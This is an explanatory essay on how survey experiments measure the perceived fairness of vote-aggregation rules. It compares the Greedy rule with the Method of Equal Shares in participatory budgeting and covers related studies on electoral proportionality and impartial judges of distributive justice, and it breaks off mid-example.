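# Perceived fairness and trustworthiness of algorithmic collective decisions: how survey experiments measure them and what the answers mean

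## Votes, aggregation rules and the ratings people give their results

When a rule turns many people's votes into one decision, some voters will think the result fair and others will not. Political scientists, economists and computer scientists study these reactions with survey experiments. They show respondents a decision, or two decisions from different rules, and ask how fair the result is and how trustworthy the method is. The answers matter to anyone choosing a rule, such as a city that wants to know whether its residents, including those who lose the vote, will accept the result.

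Much of the evidence comes from participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which projects a public budget should fund. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and more than 11,000 cases have followed worldwide, according to *Fair voting outcomes with impact and novelty compromises?*. Participatory budgeting suits this research because the stakes are concrete (a playground, a bike lane), many cities publish the votes, and two defensible ways of counting the same votes can produce quite different lists of funded projects.

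### Ballot, rule and outcome

In everyday talk, "the voting system" covers several things that a city can change separately. The ballot format is what voters fill in. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) gives examples: Rome let voters pick up to 3 projects, Strasbourg gave them 5 points to distribute among projects, and Gdynia asked them to rank 5 projects. The aggregation rule turns the completed ballots into a decision. The outcome is the list of projects that get money.

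A city such as Warsaw could keep its ballots and count them differently. Pabulib is an open library of budgeting votes. For many elections with approval ballots, where voters mark the projects they support, it now shows the recorded winners beside the winners under another rule. The second list is a recomputed outcome, meaning the result of applying one rule to ballots that people cast under another.

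Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, define an aggregation rule as a function that takes the projects, their costs, the budget and everyone's ballots, and returns a set of projects whose total cost stays within the budget. The rule is an algorithm in the sense that it is a fixed series of steps that always yields the same list from the same ballots, provided ties are settled the same way. It does not learn from past data or predict anybody's behaviour. An official could run it by hand for a small vote, and software handles the large ones. In the online tool *Method of Equal Shares* (2023), the user supplies a file of ballots and chooses how to break ties and what to do with leftover money before the tool computes the winners. People make those choices and also choose the rule, so "the algorithm decided" is an incomplete account of a result. Adding up votes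 and funding the most popular projects is also an algorithm, though few residents would call it one.

### The Greedy rule and the Method of Equal Shares

Two rules recur in the budgeting research. Both use a number, $u_i(p)$, for how much voter $i$ gains from project $p$. Voters never supply this number directly, so researchers derive it from the ballot. Under cost utilities, an approved project counts as its cost, $c_p$, so a voter who approved a 50,000-franc park gains 50,000 if the city builds it. Under cardinality utilities, every approved project counts as 1. Under both, a project the voter did not approve counts as 0.

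The Greedy rule sorts projects by total utility per unit of cost,

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i(p)}{c_p},$$

and works down the list, funding each project that still fits and skipping any that does not. With cost utilities the cost cancels out and only the number of votes remains, so this is the familiar practice of funding the most-voted projects first. The vast majority of cities do it this way, as Faliszewski and colleagues note, and there is a real argument in its favour. The rule comes within one project of maximising the voters' total utility: add a single suitable project to its list, and no affordable list has a higher total.

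A high total can still leave many people with nothing, however. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, imagine a city of four districts where residents vote only for projects close to home. The most populous district's projects all rank highest, so it takes the whole \$400,000 and the 280,000 residents of the other three get nothing. Many cities deal with this by splitting the budget among districts in advance, but then a project on a boundary has to be assigned to one district, and cyclists or parents who live all over the city cannot pool their votes.

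The Method of Equal Shares (MES) starts from the money. Peters and colleagues extended it from a rule, then called Rule X, that two of them had devised for electing committees. With $n$ voters and a budget $B$, each voter begins with a share $b_i = B/n$, which can go only towards projects that the voter supports. A project is $q$-affordable if

$$\sum_i \min\big(q \cdot u_i(p),\; b_i\big) = c_p.$$

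Here $q$ is a price per unit of utility. Each supporter pays that price times the utility they get from the project, or whatever they have left if that is less. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives an example in which a project costs €50 and has five supporters, two of whom have only €5 left. Those two pay €5 each, and the other three pay €13.33 each to cover the remaining €40. At every step MES funds the project with the lowest $q$, deducts the payments from the supporters' shares and recalculates. It stops when the supporters of each remaining project can no longer cover its cost.

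Run this way, MES often leaves much of the budget unspent. If a voter backs only one project and that project cannot win, that voter's share goes unspent. In the Polish elections that Faliszewski and colleagues analysed, plain MES spent on average 32 per cent of the funds when all projects competed citywide and 50 per cent when districts voted separately. Cities therefore add a completion step, usually Add1, which repeatedly raises every voter's starting share by one unit of currency and reruns the calculation. It stops when no further project would fit within the budget, or when the next increase would select projects that together cost more than the budget. With Add1, average spending rose to 98 per cent in the citywide case and 88 per cent with separate district votes.

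*Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* describes a drawback of adding virtual money to voters' shares. If the shares have to rise a long way, some voters end up with a lot of virtual money they could never spend, while others have used far more than their original share. Voters then no longer have equal influence on the result, which the rule was meant to give them.

MES appeals to its designers mainly because Peters and colleagues proved that it satisfies a property called extended justified representation. For approval ballots, the property applies to any group of voters and any set of projects that every one of them approves. If the group's proportional share of the budget would pay for the whole set, then at least one member must approve at least as many funded projects as the set contains. No rule can guarantee that number to every member, even in very small elections.

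The theorem proves a property of the rule. Whether people who look at a list of funded projects notice that property, or care about it, is an empirical question. It became a practical one in 2023, when Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland, all listed in *Election Results*, used MES to decide budgets. Yang and colleagues studied the question with students in Zurich the same year. Dominik Peters, who co-invented MES, also co-authored that experiment, though this is no reason to dismiss it.

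### Ten voters and three projects

The rules can select different projects from the same votes. In a small example, ten voters have a budget of 100. Projects A and B cost 50 each, and voters 1 to 6 approve both. Project C costs 40, and voters 7 to 10 approve it.

The greedy rule ranks A and B first, with six votes each, and funds them. This uses up the budget, so C, with four votes, gets nothing.

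MES gives each voter 10. With cost utilities, A is worth 50 to each of its six supporters, so the affordability condition is $6 \times 50q = 50$, which gives $q = 1/6$. The calculation for B is identical, while for C it is $4 \times 40q = 40$, so $q = 1/4$. A and B tie for the lowest $q$, and the definition of MES doesn't include a tie-breaking rule. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, a survey of budgeting rules by Rey and Maly (2023), breaks such ties arbitrarily. If A wins, its supporters pay 8.33 each and keep 1.67, which leaves the six of them with 10 in total, far less than the 50 that B costs. The four supporters of C still have 10 each, exactly enough to fund it. MES funds C and stops, having spent 90.

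Add1 changes nothing here. B is the only project left, and funding it too would bring the total cost to 140, which is over budget, so Add1 does not start. Raising the shares anyway would not help. The same two projects win up to a share of 16. At 17, voters 1 to 6 hold 102 between them, enough to fund both A and B. C is still affordable as well, and all three together exceed the budget.

| | Greedy (A and B) | MES (A and C) |
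|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 100 | 90 |
| Voters with at least one approved project funded | 6 | 10 |
| Approved projects funded, average per voter | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Voters who do better than under the other rule | 6 | 4 |

Voters 7 to 10 are four-tenths of the electorate and all approve C, which takes four-tenths of the budget. Extended justified representation therefore requires funding C or another project that at least one of them approves, and the Greedy list violates this. Yet Greedy funds more approved projects per voter, and if the ten voters rated the lists only by what they got, it would win six to four. An outsider who minded some voters getting nothing would pick the MES list. So the same two lists can get opposite ratings, depending on who rates them and what they consider.

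### What respondents rate

Perceived fairness is a respondent's own rating of how fair a result or a procedure is. These two ratings can differ, since Voter 8 might think the A-and-B list unfair but still accept that counting votes was a fair way to arrive at it. Perceived trustworthiness is a rating of whether a procedure deserves to be relied on. Giving a high rating is different from relying on the procedure, because a resident can call a method trustworthy and still demand a recount.

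Satisfaction is how content someone is with the result, and questionnaires often tie it to the person's own choices. Yang and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were "considering how you voted". Satisfaction is distinct from outcome favourability, which is how far the decision matches what the respondent wanted. Researchers can often work out favourability from the ballot alone. For voter 8 under Greedy it is zero, however satisfied voter 8 reports being. Decision acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision, whether stated in a survey or shown in behaviour. Political scientists call it losers' consent when the people who accept a decision had wanted a different one, which is a harder test because winners have little to object to.

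Survey researchers use "legitimacy", the broadest of these ideas, to mean the belief that a decision or an authority is proper and ought to be accepted. Political theorists often mean something else. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, was concerned with arguments that can establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when these go against one's own preferences. He used Lincoln's Gettysburg Address to sort these arguments into two kinds. Input-oriented arguments appeal to government *by* the people, where decisions come from what citizens say they want. Output-oriented arguments appeal to government *for* the people, where decisions solve common problems and serve the common interest, with safeguards against a majority that abuses its power. Scharpf also argued that majority rule cannot rest on expressed preferences alone unless the majority's preferences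 somehow include the welfare of the minority. This weakness in input-oriented arguments bears directly on voters 7 to 10.

Vivien Schmidt thought input and output legitimacy left out what happens in between. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), she proposed "throughput" as the missing category. Schmidt and Wood's *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) describes it as the quality of the governing process, judged by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Many scholars accept that good results can offset limited participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood argue that a good process can't make up for weaknesses in participation or results, although a bad one can cast doubt on both.

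In a budget vote, input covers who may vote and how much the ballot lets them express. Throughput covers the aggregation rule and how officials run and explain it, and output is the funded list. These categories fit only roughly, because by fairness Schmidt and Wood mean that rules apply equally, appropriately and visibly to everyone. The greedy rule could meet much of that standard if officials count honestly, even when four in ten voters get nothing. Survey researchers have to turn the categories into questions about what people believe, and some equate throughput with perceived fairness. Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues (2024) do so in *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, which analyses four Swiss studies.

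### How the experiments work

Nearly all of the experimental designs randomly assign respondents to groups that see different things. The groups are therefore alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, measured or not. If their average ratings then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from what they saw.

In a vignette experiment, respondents read a short description of an imagined decision, with some features varied at random between respondents. *When does transparency generate legitimacy?* used vignettes about decision-making in schools and measured whether people accepted the procedure. *Towards a multifaceted measure of perceived legitimacy of participatory governance* (2023) reports a vignette survey with 4,583 respondents and two questions each for input, throughput and output. Random assignment establishes that changing the description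 changed the average rating, but not why. Someone who reads that residents voted on a plan may infer that the plan is popular or that the mayor is honest, and the measured effect includes those inferences. The ratings also concern an imagined decision that doesn't affect the respondents.

A conjoint task varies several features at once, and respondents usually choose between competing profiles or rate them. Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2018), in *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, analysed the preferences of 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The study randomly varied the quality of governance arrangements' input, throughput and output, and the scope of their authority. Output mattered most, but good input and throughput each helped too, largely regardless of the output. Randomising the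 features lets researchers estimate these effects separately. The ranking of the effects is less secure than the effects themselves, because it depends on how widely each feature varies. If the outputs had ranged from very bad to very good while the input barely varied, the design would have almost guaranteed that output ranked first.

Researchers must also decide whether each person sees one version or several. In a between-subject comparison, different groups rate different versions, and the conclusions depend entirely on random assignment. In a within-subject comparison, each person rates every version, so it doesn't matter that some people give higher marks than others, and researchers can also ask which version people prefer. Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier study by Fairstein, Benadè and Gal because each participant used only one ballot format and had nothing to compare it with.

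However, people might accept the A-and-B list on its own but find it lopsided next to A and C, and residents normally see only one list on results day. In a purely within-subject comparison, researchers can randomize only the order and labelling of the versions. When they use the same order for everybody, as Yang and colleagues did with their ballot formats to avoid confusing people, practice or fatigue may explain part of any difference.

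Researchers sometimes ask the same rating question before and after some step, often an explanation of the rule. A rise in the ratings does not by itself show that the explanation worked, because people have also had longer to think and may have guessed what the researchers hope to hear. Sometimes the question changes too, as when Yang and colleagues labelled their trustworthiness scale differently the second time, a mismatch they warn readers about. Randomly assigning different explanations solves part of the problem, because researchers can then attribute a difference between the groups' changes to the explanations. To measure the effect of explaining the rule at all, they also need a group that gets no explanation.

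### Four views of the ratings

Suppose an experiment avoids all these traps and respondents still rate the A-and-C list as fairer and more trustworthy than the A-and-B list. There are four main views of what this difference shows. The first is that people recognise and prefer proportional results, which would count in favour of rules like MES. The second is that the difference is weak evidence about fairness unless the raters have no stake in the decision, because people are poor judges of their own case. The third is that respondents' fairness ratings mostly reflect satisfaction at winning or disappointment at losing. The fourth is that respondents react mainly to how the decision was made: whether they had a say, whether anyone explained the rule to them, and whether they regard the vote-counting method as an algorithm.

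## The view that people recognise and prefer proportional results

On the first view, the ratings can be taken more or less at face value. Respondents who rate the A-and-C list as fairer would do so because they noticed that the other list left some voters with nothing and thought this wrong. A city would then have a reason to adopt a proportional rule besides the theorems about it, because its residents would already accept the standard that the rule meets.

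This view holds that people prefer proportional results, even when a lopsided result would suit them better, and that they recognise a proportional result when they see one. Someone can favour proportionality in principle but fail to notice that a list of projects, such as bike lanes and tree plantings, isn't proportional. Asking people whether they like a rule described as proportional tests only their preference. Showing them a result without mentioning proportionality tests preference and recognition together, but people may then rate the result lower for an unrelated reason.

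### The Zurich experiment

The main evidence on participatory budgeting comes from an online experiment that Yang and colleagues ran in March 2023 with 180 students from Zurich's two large universities. Only 16 of them had heard of participatory budgeting, which helps here because few can have already had opinions about how to count the votes.

The students had an imaginary budget of 60,000 francs to divide among 24 projects, most of which the researchers adapted from Zurich's own 2022 vote. Each of the city's four districts (Nord, Ost, Süd and West) had two projects for transport, two for culture and two for nature. One project in each pair cost 5,000 francs and the other 10,000. Participants named the district they felt closest to, said how much they cared about each topic, and then voted several times on different ballot formats. They received a fee for taking part and could earn up to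 20 francs more. This bonus rose with the share of the budget that went to projects they had chosen, which gave them a reason to vote in earnest.

The lists they rated came from two sets of 200 voters that Yang and colleagues simulated, not from those votes. In the uniform set, each simulated voter picked five of the 24 projects at random. In the polarised set, each had a home district and a favourite topic, and gave out five points one at a time. The two projects that matched both were each six times as likely to get a point as any other project. On average, those two projects together got 1.76 of a voter's five points.

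The researchers then applied the Greedy rule and MES to both sets, using cost utilities. The two rules gave fairly similar lists for the uniform voters and quite different ones for the polarised voters. Each participant saw the two lists from one set, in a table of the 24 projects that highlighted each project's district and topic and ticked the winners in columns A and B. Column A was always Greedy and column B always MES, though participants did not know those names. The researchers told them that the results were simulated and unrelated to their own votes, so no money depended on which list they favoured.

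Fixing the labels was a small weakness, because if people tend to rate the second of two columns more generously, MES benefited every time. This tendency seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in the ratings, but switching the columns for half the participants would have shown whether it did.

### How the students rated the two lists

Participants used five-point scales to rate the fairness of each list and their satisfaction with it when they saw it. They rated fairness again after reading an explanation.

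| Average rating (1 to 5) | Greedy | MES | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.83 | 3.44 | 0.61 |
| Fairness before explanation | 2.99 | 3.61 | 0.62 |
| Fairness after explanation | 2.97 | 3.93 | 0.96 |

All three gaps are far larger than chance would produce. Individual fairness ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, so the first fairness gap is roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation and the second is a full one. These are big differences for a survey experiment, and the first appeared before anyone had told the participants how either rule worked.

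Yang and colleagues also report that 87 per cent of participants considered MES fairer than Greedy. This figure needs care because it is possible but odd, given an average gap of 0.62 on a five-point scale. Anyone who rated MES higher must have done so by at least one point, so the 87 per cent alone would have raised the average gap to 0.87 or more. For the gap to be 0.62, the other 13 per cent would have had to favour Greedy by about two points each, with nobody rating the lists equally.

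The 87 per cent figure most likely counts everyone who rated MES *at least as fair* as Greedy, including people who gave the two lists the same mark. Yang and colleagues do not report how many people did so, but the appendix supports this reading. It reports a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size and checks whether one side holds more of the high ranks. The p-value was 6.6 in ten million. If 157 of the 180 participants had strictly preferred MES, a paired test of this kind would have given about one in a billion, several hundred times smaller, even if the other 23 held all the largest differences. MES still comes out ahead on this reading, but the size of its majority is unknown and may not be overwhelming.

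The results on personal gain are more relevant to the view that the ratings express a norm. For each participant, Yang and colleagues counted how many of the five projects picked on one of the ballots were also on each list, and correlated this number with the ratings. Participants who gained more from the Greedy list rated it as fairer (a correlation of 0.21). There was no such link for MES (0.02), so those who got little from the MES list thought it about as fair as those who got a lot.

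Satisfaction followed a different pattern, rising with personal gain under both rules and more steeply under Greedy. When gain was measured in francs instead of projects, its correlation with satisfaction was 0.43 for Greedy and 0.20 for MES. So participants seem to have used "fair" to mean something other than "good for me", at least when they looked at the MES list.

The first correlation (0.21) is statistically distinguishable from zero and the second (0.02) is not, but this does not establish that they differ from each other. A rough calculation that treats them as coming from separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. MES also evens out what voters get, which may leave too little variation in gain to produce a clear correlation. That can't fully explain the contrast, however, because gain still varied enough to correlate with satisfaction.

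### What the explanations changed

After the first ratings, the researchers divided participants into three groups and gave each a different explanation. The first group read about 100 words on how each rule works, with a simple diagram. The second saw a graph of how much the 200 simulated voters got from each list. It showed that Greedy left more voters with nothing and gave some a great deal, while most voters got a moderate amount under MES. The third group saw pie charts comparing each district's share of the population with its share of the spending under each list, and similar charts for the three topics. The MES spending followed the population more closely than the Greedy spending did.

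Yang and colleagues report the changes on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral.

| Explanation | Fairness of Greedy | Fairness of MES | Trustworthiness of MES |
|---|---|---|---|
| How each rule works | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.54 to 1.03 | 0.43 to 0.92 |
| What simulated voters got | slightly negative to slightly positive | 0.63 to 0.80 | rose substantially |
| Shares by district and topic | near neutral to −0.31 | 0.64 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.88 |

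Ratings of MES rose in every group, but every participant got an explanation of some kind, so the increase may have come from the explanations or from seeing the same table a second time. The trustworthiness ratings are even harder to compare because the scale labels changed.

Comparisons between the groups are more reliable, and the ratings of Greedy are the most relevant. The pie charts lowered its perceived fairness by around three-tenths of a point, while the other explanations left it about the same or raised it slightly. Seeing the table a second time can't explain this difference, since all three groups did. The obvious explanation is that the charts showed shares of the population and shares of the money side by side, and participants thought less of Greedy's list because they saw that the two did not match. This is the experiment's most direct support for a norm of proportionality,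 but it rests on about 60 people per group, and Yang and colleagues report no test of whether the changes differ between groups.

Among participants who read how the rules work, 87 per cent said they understood Greedy "a lot" or "a great deal" and only 49 per cent said so of MES, yet they rated MES as fairer and more trustworthy. Perhaps they grasped the principle without following the arithmetic. The wording of the description may also have influenced their ratings. It told them that MES divides the budget so that each voter has a share, and splits the cost of a project "equally among its supporters", whereas Greedy selects projects "simply based on the numbers of votes". Most readers could guess from this wording which rule was meant to be fair, without understanding either algorithm.

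### Votes and seats in four countries

Elections offer a simpler test of recognition, because votes and seats can both be given as percentages, which anyone can compare. In the British general election of 2015, the UK Independence Party won 12.6 per cent of the vote and a single seat. Many people called this unfair. But the party's supporters had also lost, and we cannot tell from their complaints alone whether the rule or the defeat bothered them. Surveys taken after real elections have the same problem, since disproportional rules usually help large parties and hurt small ones.

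In *Do people want a 'fairer' electoral system?*, Plescia, Blais and Högström (2020) randomised both how well a respondent's party did and how closely the seats matched the votes. People in Austria, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom voted in invented elections and then saw the results. Their party won either 44 or 14 per cent of the vote, and the seats either matched the votes or favoured the larger parties. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they were with the voting rules they had just used. Each took part in two elections, so the researchers could also see how the same person reacted when the seats became more or less proportional.

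People whose party had done well were more satisfied with the rules, a difference that Plescia, Blais and Högström describe as statistically significant but "not very large". Disproportional seat allocations significantly lowered satisfaction among supporters of both small and large parties. Within individuals, satisfaction also fell when a respondent moved from a proportional election to a disproportional one, and rose when the order was reversed. It did not change significantly when both elections were of the same kind.

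The large parties' supporters provide the most useful evidence here. Supporters of a party with 14 per cent of the vote could rate a disproportional result low because it is unfair or because it hurts their party. Supporters of a party with 44 per cent had a selfish reason to like the disproportional result, since it gave their party extra seats, but they were still less satisfied with it. This is hard to explain without some preference for seats that match votes.

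Plescia and colleagues also expected people to prefer what they were used to. Austrians and Swedes, who vote under proportional systems, would then object most to disproportional results, and the British least. If anything, the pattern was the opposite, with a stronger reaction in a country whose elections are not proportional. The researchers acknowledge that four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is some evidence against the idea that respondents simply preferred what was familiar.

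We cannot infer from the four-country experiment how far the preference holds when people care who wins. Its parties were invented and had one-line programmes, so respondents had little loyalty to them and little reason to want extra seats for them. *Are voters' views about proportional outcomes shaped by partisan preferences?* (Blais, Sevi and Plescia, 2021) examined this question during a real election, where respondents had parties of their own to support. Respondents in the four-country experiment also rated their satisfaction with the rules, not fairness, so treating their ratings as judgements of fairness is a further inference, though a reasonable one.

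### When respondents can also see the government

Blais and Plescia also belonged to a larger team whose findings do not fit easily with this. In the spring of 2020, the team surveyed 15,414 people in 15 West European countries for *What Kind of Electoral Outcome do People Think is Good for Democracy?* (Blais, Bol and colleagues, 2021). Each respondent saw five election results, drawn at random from a set of 15, and rated how good each one was for democracy, with 0 as the worst score and 10 as the best. The results were real, one from each country, but the researchers removed the country names and replaced the party names with Party A, Party B and so on. Respondents saw only each party's share of the votes, its share of the seats, and whether it was in the government.

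To measure how far seats departed from votes, the team used the Gallagher index,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (v_i - s_i)^2},$$

where $v_i$ is party $i$'s percentage of the votes and $s_i$ its percentage of the seats. The index is 0 when the two match exactly. Suppose three parties win 44, 42 and 14 per cent of the votes and receive 55, 41 and 4 per cent of the seats. The differences are 11, 1 and 10 points, which gives an index of about 10.5.

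Across about 63,700 ratings, the estimated effect of the index rounded to zero. Respondents reacted to the government instead. Each additional governing party lowered the rating by 0.23 points. A government with a majority of seats scored 0.32 points higher than one without, and each additional ten percentage points in the governing parties' combined vote share raised the rating by 0.33. More parties in parliament also raised the rating slightly, but this effect disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Germany's 2013 result had the highest average rating, 5.78, and Spain's 2016 result had the lowest, 4.64. Blais and colleagues conclude that West Europeans do not care much whether seats match votes, and want a majority government made up of few parties with a large combined share of the vote.

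These findings weaken the four-country result, but the method behind them has a limitation that is easy to miss because the sample is large. The researchers randomised which results each person saw, but not the features of those results. The results came from only 15 real elections, which differed in their number of parties and type of government as well as in disproportionality, and a statistical model can only partly separate the effects of these features. Plescia and her co-authors varied disproportionality by itself, so their design is better for the narrow question of whether disproportionality lowers ratings.

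The layout of the tables may also matter. Respondents had to compare two columns of decimals across seven or more parties to notice disproportionality, but only had to read a column of yeses and noes to see who governed. When Blais and colleagues analysed each country separately, disproportionality lowered the ratings significantly in four (Denmark, France, Norway and Portugal) and raised them significantly in none. The effects were small, but this looks more like many respondents failing to notice disproportionality than not caring about it.

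The question also covered more than fairness. A respondent could think it fair that seats match votes and still judge the result bad for democracy because it led to an unstable coalition of six parties. The survey does show that other considerations can draw attention away from proportionality. When respondents saw only votes and seats, they reacted to the mismatch, but when they could also see who would govern, they focused mostly on that. Budget votes don't form a government, so this consideration doesn't apply to them, but residents may have others, such as whether the winning projects are any good.

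### Asking about proportionality by name

A conjoint experiment can directly compare how much people value proportionality and other features of an electoral system. *Electoral system preferences of citizens compared* (Linhart, Jankowski and Tepe, 2023) reports one with 3,739 people in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Each respondent chose five times between two imaginary electoral systems, which varied at random in six features: how closely seats match votes, how small a party can be and still win seats, how likely a clear majority is, whether people can vote for individual candidates, how simple the system is, and how widely society accepts it.

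The researchers report how often people chose a system with a given feature, averaged over its other features. A value of 0.5 means the feature made no difference. Systems that always guaranteed a match between votes and seats scored 0.58, and those that did not guarantee it scored about 0.40. This feature affected people's choices most, followed by clear majorities. The order of the features was much the same for people with little political knowledge as for people with a lot. Left-wing respondents cared about proportionality more than others did, but it also came first for those in the centre and on the right. Its effect was strongest in the United Kingdom, as in the four-country experiment.

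Voters of the largest party in each country were an exception. They ranked clear majorities first and proportionality lower, as self-interest predicts, since a large party is the most likely to win a clear majority. This is compatible with the finding that large-party supporters disliked disproportional seats, because a person can want seats to match votes but want a majority able to govern somewhat more. The ranking suggests that the weight people give to proportionality depends partly on the size of the party they support.

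Respondents in the conjoint study read descriptions of electoral systems, not election results. The descriptions said that "equality between vote shares and seat shares" was always guaranteed, mostly guaranteed, partially guaranteed or not guaranteed, and guaranteed equality is hard to oppose. Linhart and colleagues chose this wording because some people had trouble understanding "proportionality" when the survey was tested. The study is therefore good evidence that people like proportionality when it is explained to them, but it doesn't show whether they would recognise it unaided. The 15-country survey suggests that many would not.

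The Zurich pie charts are consistent with this. They showed the shares explicitly, and Greedy's rating fell. But the students preferred the MES list even before they saw any chart, so they were already responding to something in the plain table of ticks.

### What the students could see in the MES list

The lists from the uniform set, which Yang and colleagues print in full, offer several candidates. The totals below come from adding up their table by district.

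| District | Share of votes | Greedy (francs) | MES (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord | 25% | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Ost | 24% | 0 | 10,000 |
| Süd | 25% | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| West | 26% | 10,000 | 15,000 |

A student who compared the votes with the money would have noticed that projects in Ost drew almost a quarter of the votes and got nothing under Greedy, which is the kind of recognition the first view is about. But a student who thought that each part of a city should get something would have disliked the Greedy list without looking at the votes, and the table highlighted the districts. Spending was also less even across topics under Greedy, where transport projects took half of the budget, compared with a third under MES.

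The experiment cannot separate these two reactions because the imaginary city's four districts had six projects each, and in both simulations the voters' support was spread about equally among the districts. A proportional division of the money was therefore nearly the same as an equal one. To tell the reactions apart, researchers would need districts of unequal size. If one district had 60 per cent of the voters, another 30 and the last 10, someone who wanted proportionality would favour spending in those shares, and someone who wanted an even spread would favour a third for each.

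Students may also have responded to a simpler cue, the number of ticks in each column, and taken more ticks as a better result. MES funded 11 projects from the uniform votes and Greedy funded 9, because MES chose four cheap projects where Greedy chose two expensive ones. The projects on the MES list also had more votes in total, 267 against 229, so a student who wanted as many votes as possible to go to funded projects would have chosen MES without considering proportionality. MES funded more projects outside the simulation too. In Aarau's vote it funded 17, and Greedy would have funded 7.

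Respondents in the 15-country survey also preferred to have more voters on the winning side. They cared a good deal about the share of voters who had backed the governing parties, but ignored how closely seats matched votes. A wish for broad support explains their ratings better than a wish for proportional seats.

One result from Zurich points the other way. Participants who saw the graph of what each simulated voter got could see that Greedy left more people with nothing. If they had cared mostly about the number of winners, Greedy's perceived fairness should have dropped, but it rose slightly. It dropped only among participants who saw the shares by district and topic. This suggests that proportionality or an even spread mattered more to participants than the number of winners. However, the statistics accompanying the graph also showed that the average voter had approved a larger part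 of the Greedy spending, which may have offset the effect of seeing more people left with nothing.

Yang and colleagues report average ratings across the two simulations, but separate ratings would also help. The polarised voters had home districts and favourite topics, so there were real groups for a rule to represent or neglect, whereas the uniform voters chose at random. If students recognised the fair treatment of groups, they should have preferred MES by a wider margin in the polarised case. If they were only counting ticks and districts, the uniform case might have been enough to produce the preference.

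MES tends to produce longer lists of projects, more winners and a wider spread across districts. It is reasonable to expect residents who like any of these features to rate MES above Greedy, at least in cities that resemble the imaginary Zurich. A city choosing a rule still needs to know why residents prefer MES, because other rules can supply each feature separately. Splitting the budget among districts in advance guarantees every district some money, though this has its own drawbacks. If residents mainly want a long list of projects, the Greedy rule with cardinality utilities will usually provide one, since it ranks projects by votes per franc and so favours cheap ones, but it does not protect minorities.

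Only MES or a rule with a similar guarantee protects groups whose members live all over the city, such as cyclists. Public opinion is a reason to choose MES only if residents care about those groups too. The pie charts by topic come closest to testing this, but the participants who saw them also saw the charts by district, and gave one rating after seeing both.

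## The view that fairness should be judged by people with no stake

The Zurich students rated budgets for an imaginary city, so they had nothing to gain or lose from either list. On the second view this is a merit, because people are good at finding reasons why a result that benefits them is fair and one that harms them is unfair. Supporters of this view therefore give more weight to an impartial judge, meaning someone who evaluates or chooses a result for a group without gaining or losing by it. Anyone who wants to know how residents feel about their own budget may still see the students' lack of a stake as a defect.

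### Justice by questionnaire

Economists have been asking people with no stake to judge fairness since the 1980s. In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to divide 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones could extract 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith could extract 50 from either. If each man takes half of each fruit, both get 600 milligrams. If Jones takes all the grapefruits and Smith all the avocados, the total is as large as possible, but Jones gets 1,200 and Smith 600. If Jones takes eight grapefruits and Smith everything else, both get 800, which is the most the worse-off man can get.

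About four in five respondents chose the last division. Each division fits a different principle, so Yaari and Bar-Hillel could infer the principle from the choice without asking respondents to name it. The answers also depended on what was at stake for Jones and Smith. When Yaari and Bar-Hillel described similar quantities as tastes instead of nutritional needs in another version, fewer than a third chose the division that was best for the worse-off man.

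Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert describe the general method in *Empirical Social Choice* (2012). Researchers find a case where principles that theorists disagree about recommend different results, describe it in everyday language and ask respondents for the best or most just solution. Then they change one feature and see whether the answers change. In one of Gaertner's cases, a small society can spend a sum of money on either a disabled person or the education of a gifted child. Later versions add more people who would benefit if the money went to education. Respondents who give absolute priority to the worst-off person should always choose to help the disabled person, while those who add up benefits should switch to education once enough people would benefit.

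Asking people with no stake rules out self-interest as an explanation of their answers. When voter 8 in the ten-voter example calls the A-and-B list unfair, voter 8 may be objecting on principle or because project C was left out, and may not know which. An outsider who gives the same answer has lost nothing. Outsiders' answers can still reflect other motives, though. For example, an outsider who dislikes avocados might give less weight to Smith's liking for them. Respondents also have little reason to think hard about a questionnaire on Jones and Smith, because their answers have no consequences.

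### Choosing for five strangers

Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, dealt with both problems. Their judges were 405 Swiss students in Zurich, who chose on behalf of groups of five online workers. The workers had ranked tasks such as transcribing audio and filtering hate speech, and each option was a different assignment of the five tasks to the five workers. The students saw how every worker ranked the options, but the options were shown as abstract symbols, so the students did not know which worker would do which task and could not overrule a preference they found odd. One student in four had a real group, and no student could tell which decision might be real, so anyone who cared about the workers had a reason to take every decision seriously. The students' own pay did not depend on these choices.

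Many of the rules such a judge might follow are scoring rules. With three options, a scoring rule gives an option 1 point for each person who ranks it first, $s$ points for each who ranks it second and nothing for a last place. The rule is ordinary plurality voting if $s = 0$ and the Borda count if $s = 1/2$. A value above one-half favours compromise, because giving a person their second choice instead of their last adds more points than giving them their first instead of their second.

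Suppose three workers rank the options Z, Y, X and the other two rank them X, Y, Z. The scores are

$$X = 2, \qquad Y = 5s, \qquad Z = 3.$$

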